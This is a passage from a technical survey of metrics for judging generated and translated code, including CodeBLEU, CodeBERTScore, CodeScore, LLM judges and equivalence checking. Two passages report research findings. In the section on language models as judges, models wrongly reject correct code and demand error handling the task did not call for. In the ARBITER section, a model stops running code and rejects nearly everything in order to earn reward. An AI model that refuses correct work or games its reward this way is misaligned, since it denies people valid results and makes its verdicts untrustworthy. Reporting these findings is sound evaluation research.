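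CodeBLEU is still used for code that is awkward to run. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) covers embedded software, which controls devices such as sensors and motors. It uses CodeBLEU to score newly written code, but scores only the main loop and the parts that switch between states, so that setup code doesn't affect the result. A program translated from one operating system to another, however, has to compile, run and pass every test.

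### How CodeBLEU works

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores:

$$\mathrm{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU} + \beta\,\mathrm{BLEU_{weight}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Match_{ast}} + \delta\,\mathrm{Match_{df}}$$

Each of them usually has a weight of 0.25. The first is ordinary BLEU. The second counts only single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` and `int` five times the weight of other tokens.

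The third score compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. For example, a return statement might contain a division, which contains an addition. CodeBLEU removes the leaves of the tree, such as variable names, and calculates what share of the reference's subtrees also appears in the candidate.

The fourth score compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues describe a function that should return the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable. CodeBLEU replaces variable names with numbers before this comparison, so renaming a variable everywhere doesn't lower the score.

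Ren and colleagues work through an example in which a short candidate function differs from the reference in four places. The candidate has `float` instead of `int`, `c` instead of `d`, and `0.0` instead of `0`, and it lacks a closing bracket.

| Part | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of one to four tokens | 75.43 |
| Weighted tokens | Keywords count five times | 74.91 |
| Syntax tree | 13 of 21 subtrees match | 61.90 |
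| Data flow | 2 of 3 links match | 66.67 |
| CodeBLEU | Average of the four | 69.73 |

CodeBLEU is lower than BLEU here, as Ren and colleagues intended. But the candidate wouldn't compile, because it lacks a bracket and uses an undeclared variable. Its computational accuracy is therefore 0, which a reader couldn't infer from the CodeBLEU score of 69.73.

In the second example, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable name. The text gives it a BLEU score of 75.71 and a CodeBLEU score of 88.04, though the figure's caption gives lower values for both. CodeBLEU therefore ranks the two candidates correctly.

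It doesn't do so for the averaging function that TransCoder mistranslated. Candidate 1 has "/" where it needs "//", and candidate 2 is correct but has different variable names:

| Part | Candidate 1 (wrong) | Candidate 2 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 87.6 | 29.6 |
| Weighted tokens | 95.8 | 83.3 |
| Syntax tree | 100 | 100 |
| Data flow | 100 | 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 95.9 | 78.2 |

The division operator is a leaf of the tree, so CodeBLEU removes it before comparing. The data flow also matches because both versions calculate the result from the same two arguments. The new parts reduce the gap between the candidates from 58 points to 18, but the wrong function still scores higher. Ren and colleagues recommend raising the weights of the last two parts to 0.4 each, which reduces the gap to 7 points without reversing it.

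### What the validation tested

Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU with human ratings on three tasks: writing Java from descriptions, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java. Ten people who knew both languages rated 200 outputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then calculated how closely each system's average rating followed its automatic score:

| Correlation with human ratings | Writing code | Translation | Fixing bugs |
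|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

Each of these correlations is based on only three or four systems. With three systems, as in the bug-fixing task, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation at least as strong as 0.979 about 13% of the time. The differences between the rows are therefore weak evidence that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU. Exact match did almost as well as CodeBLEU on translation and better on bug fixing.

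One of the four translation "systems" was a group of human experts. Their translations scored 84.75 on CodeBLEU, so even good code lost about 15 points for differing from the reference. The best model scored only two points lower than the experts.

The study also ran no code. It tested whether CodeBLEU agrees with people's opinions of a program, and those opinions may not match whether the program works. For example, a reader can easily overlook a "/" that should be "//".

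### CodeBLEU also depends on the language

CodeBLEU requires a list of keywords, a parser and a method for extracting data flow for each language. Ren and colleagues took their parser from tree-sitter, an open-source tool, which reduces the work for languages it supports. For *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026) had to write their own version of CodeBLEU for Dart, a language used in many phone apps. Their version extracts data flow with a simplified rule about variable names, so its scores may not be comparable with CodeBLEU scores in other languages.

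By comparison, a harness that only passes text in and reads text out can need just four lines of settings for a new language. The first part of the 2020 objection therefore applies to CodeBLEU about as much as to CA. CodeBLEU does better on the other two parts because it needs no compiler and very little machine time, and can score a method without the rest of its project. But it still needs a reference, and code that doesn't parse may get only a partial comparison.

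### How well text scores agree with execution

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six text scores with the judgements of software developers, but it didn't run the code either. For short pieces of Python, none of the scores reliably identified which of two models the developers preferred when the models scored less than 5 points apart. For longer code implementing cards in the game Hearthstone, the threshold was 2 points. ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, did better than BLEU and CodeBLEU.

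Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, did compare text scores with test results. Their own score uses a neural network to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its role in the surrounding code. Two different names with the same role should get similar numbers. Each token in the reference is then paired with the most similar token in the candidate, and the average similarity is the recall, *R*. Pairing in the other direction gives the precision, *P*. The final score gives more weight to recall, so leaving something out costs more than adding something unnecessary:

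$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P + R}$$

In one example from the CodeBERTScore paper, the reference code returns an object's position in a list. A candidate that only returns whether the object is in the list shares more text with the reference than a correct candidate that uses a different loop does. BLEU gives the wrong candidate a higher score, while CodeBERTScore ranks the correct one higher.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scores on HumanEval solutions written by OpenAI's Codex. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if higher scores always go with correct code and 0 if there is no relationship:

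| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CodeBLEU was slightly better than BLEU in three languages and worse in Python. METEOR, an older measure for translation between human languages, was slightly ahead of CodeBERTScore in Java and JavaScript, although Zhou and colleagues describe CodeBERTScore as the best of the scores they tested. CodeBERTScore also depends on the language, because the researchers trained a separate network for each one. *MATCH* (2025) reports further improvement from training a network directly on whether HumanEval solutions passed their tests.

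Recent tests of CodeBLEU found weaker agreement with execution. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilation, which converts machine instructions back into more readable code. They had a Meta model decompile 1,024 randomly generated C programs, then recompiled the results and checked whether each program still calculated the same value. For programs compiled without optimisation, the correlation between CodeBLEU and a correct result was −0.05, and failures had a slightly higher average score than successes (0.85 and 0.84). With optimisation, the correlation was 0.35. These figures may not apply to ordinary translation, because random programs are unlike most human-written code and the researchers applied CodeBLEU to low-level instructions.

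Abualazm and colleagues had models reconstruct Dart functions from compiled programs, with ten attempts at each of 141 tasks. The correlation between a task's best CodeBLEU score and its pass@10 was between 0.22 and 0.25. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, the solved task has the higher CodeBLEU score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Compiling also predicted passing poorly, since only 21% to 23% of the candidates that compiled passed the tests.

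*PROBE* found better agreement for whole models, as those with more correct solutions to contest problems generally had higher CodeBLEU scores. *PROBE* compared each candidate with every available reference and kept the highest score, which reduces the penalty for choosing a different correct approach. Similarly, TransCoder's average BLEU and CA scores put the six translation directions in the same order.

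Even averages can miss a large change, however. When Abualazm and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B further on Dart code, its CodeBLEU score fell only from 0.767 to 0.746, while its pass@1 fell by almost 90%, from 6.36% to 0.71%. The two scores come from different sets of functions, but CodeBLEU alone would have given a reader little reason to suspect a problem.

Some studies still report text scores alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) compares four language models on 24 functions using BLEU and CodeBLEU. Its results include a baseline from an earlier study that copies the source code unchanged. Copying Java and labeling it C# gives a BLEU score of 77.15 because the two languages look similar. Most of the copied code wouldn't compile, yet copying scored higher than GPT-4o in 10 of the 12 translation directions. The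 comparison isn't exact, because the baseline probably used a larger sample of functions.

DeepSeek-V3 scored between 95 and 99 in every direction. Two programmers rarely write a function in almost the same words, so DeepSeek-V3 may have seen the reference functions during training. Memorised answers also inflate CA, but they inflate a text score more, because it rises when a model reproduces the reference's exact wording.

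### Predicting test results

In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict what would happen if someone ran the code. They objected to running it for much the same reasons as Ren and colleagues, and added that generated code might delete files or contain a virus.

One example of the problem with text scores uses bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. A candidate with "=" where it needs ">" doesn't run, but its CodeBLEU score is 0.884. A correct version with different names and an early exit scores 0.265.

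To create training data, Dong and colleagues collected Python problems and had several models write solutions. They ran each solution on more than 100 tests per problem on average and recorded two results: the share of tests it passed, and whether it ran without an error. CodeScore learns to predict both from the candidate and either a reference, a description or both. Its training penalty for the first prediction is the squared error:

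$$\left(\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share}\right)^2$$

If a candidate passes 80 of 100 tests and the model predicts 0.7, the penalty is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01.

Dong and colleagues report that CodeScore's correlation with test results is up to 0.59 higher than that of other scores. But CodeScore predicts the share of tests a candidate passes, while CA counts a candidate as wrong even if it passes 99% of its tests. In the study's largest test set, only about 0.1% of the solutions passed every test, so a model could predict the share quite accurately there without learning to distinguish correct code from code that is almost correct.

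CodeScore also shifts the work of running code to the training stage. Someone has to run hundreds of thousands of programs to train it, and would have to do so again for another language. This could be worthwhile for ranking millions of candidates in the same language. For a few thousand short functions, running the tests takes so little computing that predicting the results saves almost nothing.

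### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also read a program and judge whether it is correct, without special training or a reference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models this way on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of small buggy programs. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. In some settings, one model accepted no wrong programs but rejected many correct ones.

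Newer models have the same tendency, to very different degrees. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports results for twelve current models on Verilog, a language for designing chips. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. In an earlier study it cites, the judge was too strict partly because it required error handling that the task didn't call for.

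These rates can greatly change a score. Suppose a model writes correct code 90% of the time and a judge accepts 3.5% of wrong candidates. If the judge rejects 2% of correct candidates, the observed score is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.035, or about 89%. If it rejects 59% of them, the score is about 37%. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's error rates on code of the same kind before using its verdicts, and that requires programs already known to be right or wrong.

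Some judges now run their own tests. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained one called ARBITER for programming contests. It reads the problem and a candidate solution, and can write and run code in a sandbox, but it doesn't see the official tests or a reference solution. If it rejects the candidate, it must also supply a small program that generates an input on which the candidate fails. A separate system checks that the input is valid and that the candidate fails on it.

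The researchers tested ARBITER on 900 C++ programs, a third of them correct:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, easier problems | Correct verdicts, harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every program | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading only | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, able to run code | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| ARBITER (the same model after training) | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 94.8% | 82.4% |

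Without training or tools, the Qwen model did no better than rejecting everything. Being able to run code helped on the easier problems, but on the harder ones the model also needed training. A stronger model can partly make up for not running the code, as Claude Opus 4.8 did. Another model that only read the code reached 90.8% on the harder problems.

In a training run with ARBITER's settings, the judge made both kinds of error on the harder problems. It rejected about 23% of the correct programs and accepted roughly 11% of the wrong ones. About 22% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Both error rates are higher than an evaluator would want for computing CA.

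But ARBITER can find mistakes that fixed tests miss. Deng and colleagues also tried it on 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. ARBITER rejected 83.4% of these and produced a valid failing input for 50.7%. Every program in this set was wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often ARBITER rejects correct code.

Anyone can rerun the failing inputs, and a valid one proves that the candidate is wrong, regardless of how reliable the judge is. There is no equivalent evidence when the judge accepts a program.

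When Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, it almost stopped running code, going from 4.9 tool calls per program to less than one. Most of the training programs were wrong, so it could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. They then changed the reward so that most of the credit for rejecting a program depended on providing an input that actually made it fail.

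The 2020 objection still applies to ARBITER. It needs a sandbox and a compiler to run candidates, and checking its failing inputs requires a reference solution and a program that recognises valid input. It also uses far more computation than a fixed test, but it saves the work of writing tests for each new problem.

### Proving that two functions are equivalent

Testing and judging both leave open the possibility that an untried input would expose a mistake. Equivalence checking can rule that out within stated limits. Instead of choosing inputs, the evaluator asks whether any input exists for which the two functions differ. For the C++ averaging function and its Python translation with "//", the question is whether there are integers *a* and *b* such that

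$$\operatorname{trunc}\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) \neq \left\lfloor \frac{a+b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

"Trunc" drops the fraction, as C++ does, and the brackets on the right mean rounding down, as in Python. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can answer questions like this. It either finds such values, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer. Here it could return *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, for which C++ gives 0 and Python gives −1.

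The evaluator can then add the conditions that *a* and *b* are not negative and that their sum fits in a 32-bit integer. Now there is no solution, so the functions agree on all the remaining pairs, which are far too many to test one at a time.

Functions with branches need an extra step called symbolic execution. The tool runs the function with symbols in place of numbers and records the conditions that lead to each result. For an array with two elements, *a* and *b*, the faulty largest-element function that starts from 0 has four possible paths:

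| Conditions | Function returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *a* > 0 and *b* > *a* | *b* | *b* |
| *a* > 0 and *b* ≤ *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *a* ≤ 0 and *b* > 0 | *b* | *b* |
| *a* ≤ 0 and *b* ≤ 0 | 0 | the larger of *a* and *b* |

The solver looks for values that make the last two columns differ. It finds them in the fourth row, for instance when both elements are −1. Random inputs like TransCoder's would usually miss this mistake.

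The method's limits come mostly from loops. Each extra element doubles the number of paths through this function, so an array of 30 elements produces more than a billion paths. Tools can combine paths to reduce the work, but they usually set a maximum array length. If a tool finds no difference for arrays of up to five elements, the functions might still differ for arrays of six.

A mathematical proof can remove the limit. For a corrected version of the function, the proof would show that after each step the stored number is the largest element so far. If this is true after the first step and stays true after each later one, it holds for arrays of any length. Someone has to find a suitable statement for each loop, which is often the hardest part, and a proof checker can then verify the reasoning. Näumann and colleagues note that no method can settle every case automatically.

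Equivalence checking depends on language tools even more than CA does. A harness can call the compiler, but an equivalence checker needs a precise description of what each operation in the language means and of any library functions the code calls. If the description wrongly defined Python's "//" as dropping the fraction, the tool would report that the two averaging functions are equivalent for all integers. CBMC, an open-source tool that checks C programs up to a set number of loop steps, has a separate version for Java. Comparing a C++ function with a Python one requires descriptions of both languages in the same logic.

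*CrossPyEval* is designed to reduce this work for less common languages. A language model first translates the code into Python, and an SMT solver checks that the translation is consistent with the original. The system then analyses the Python version before the final evaluation. The evaluator can therefore concentrate on one well-supported language, but the final verdict could be wrong if the solver misses a difference between the two versions.

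### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the code can run and what the evaluator has to compare it with:

| Situation | Better choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A function or program that can run, with a reference or tests | CA | Untested inputs can hide mistakes |
| Code that can't run, with a reference | CodeBLEU or CodeBERTScore, averaged over many candidates | Says little about whether one candidate works |
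| Very many candidates in a language with plenty of test results for training | A predictor such as CodeScore, to choose which candidates to run | May not separate correct code from nearly correct code |
| A program that can run, with a description but no tests or reference | A language model that runs its own tests | Accepts some wrong code and rejects some correct code |
| A short function in which a rare mistake would be costly | Equivalence checking | Needs a precise description of the language, and usually limits on loops |

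Before using a text score, an evaluator should check whether the code can be made to run. The shopping-basket method needs only a small class with a tax rate and a list of items, and an `Item` class whose `price` method returns a fixed number. Programmers often write such stand-ins for their own tests, and a language model could probably write many of them. The evaluator can check a stand-in by running the reference code with it. Stand-ins are much harder to write when a function depends on a database or a physical device, because they have to imitate more complicated behaviour.

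Text scores can also be useful when models are too weak to pass any tests. As Evtikhiev and colleagues point out, one of two failed programs may be much easier for a developer to fix, but both get a CA of zero. The thresholds from their study are a sensible precaution here. For short Python code, a gap of less than 5 points isn't enough to say which model is better.
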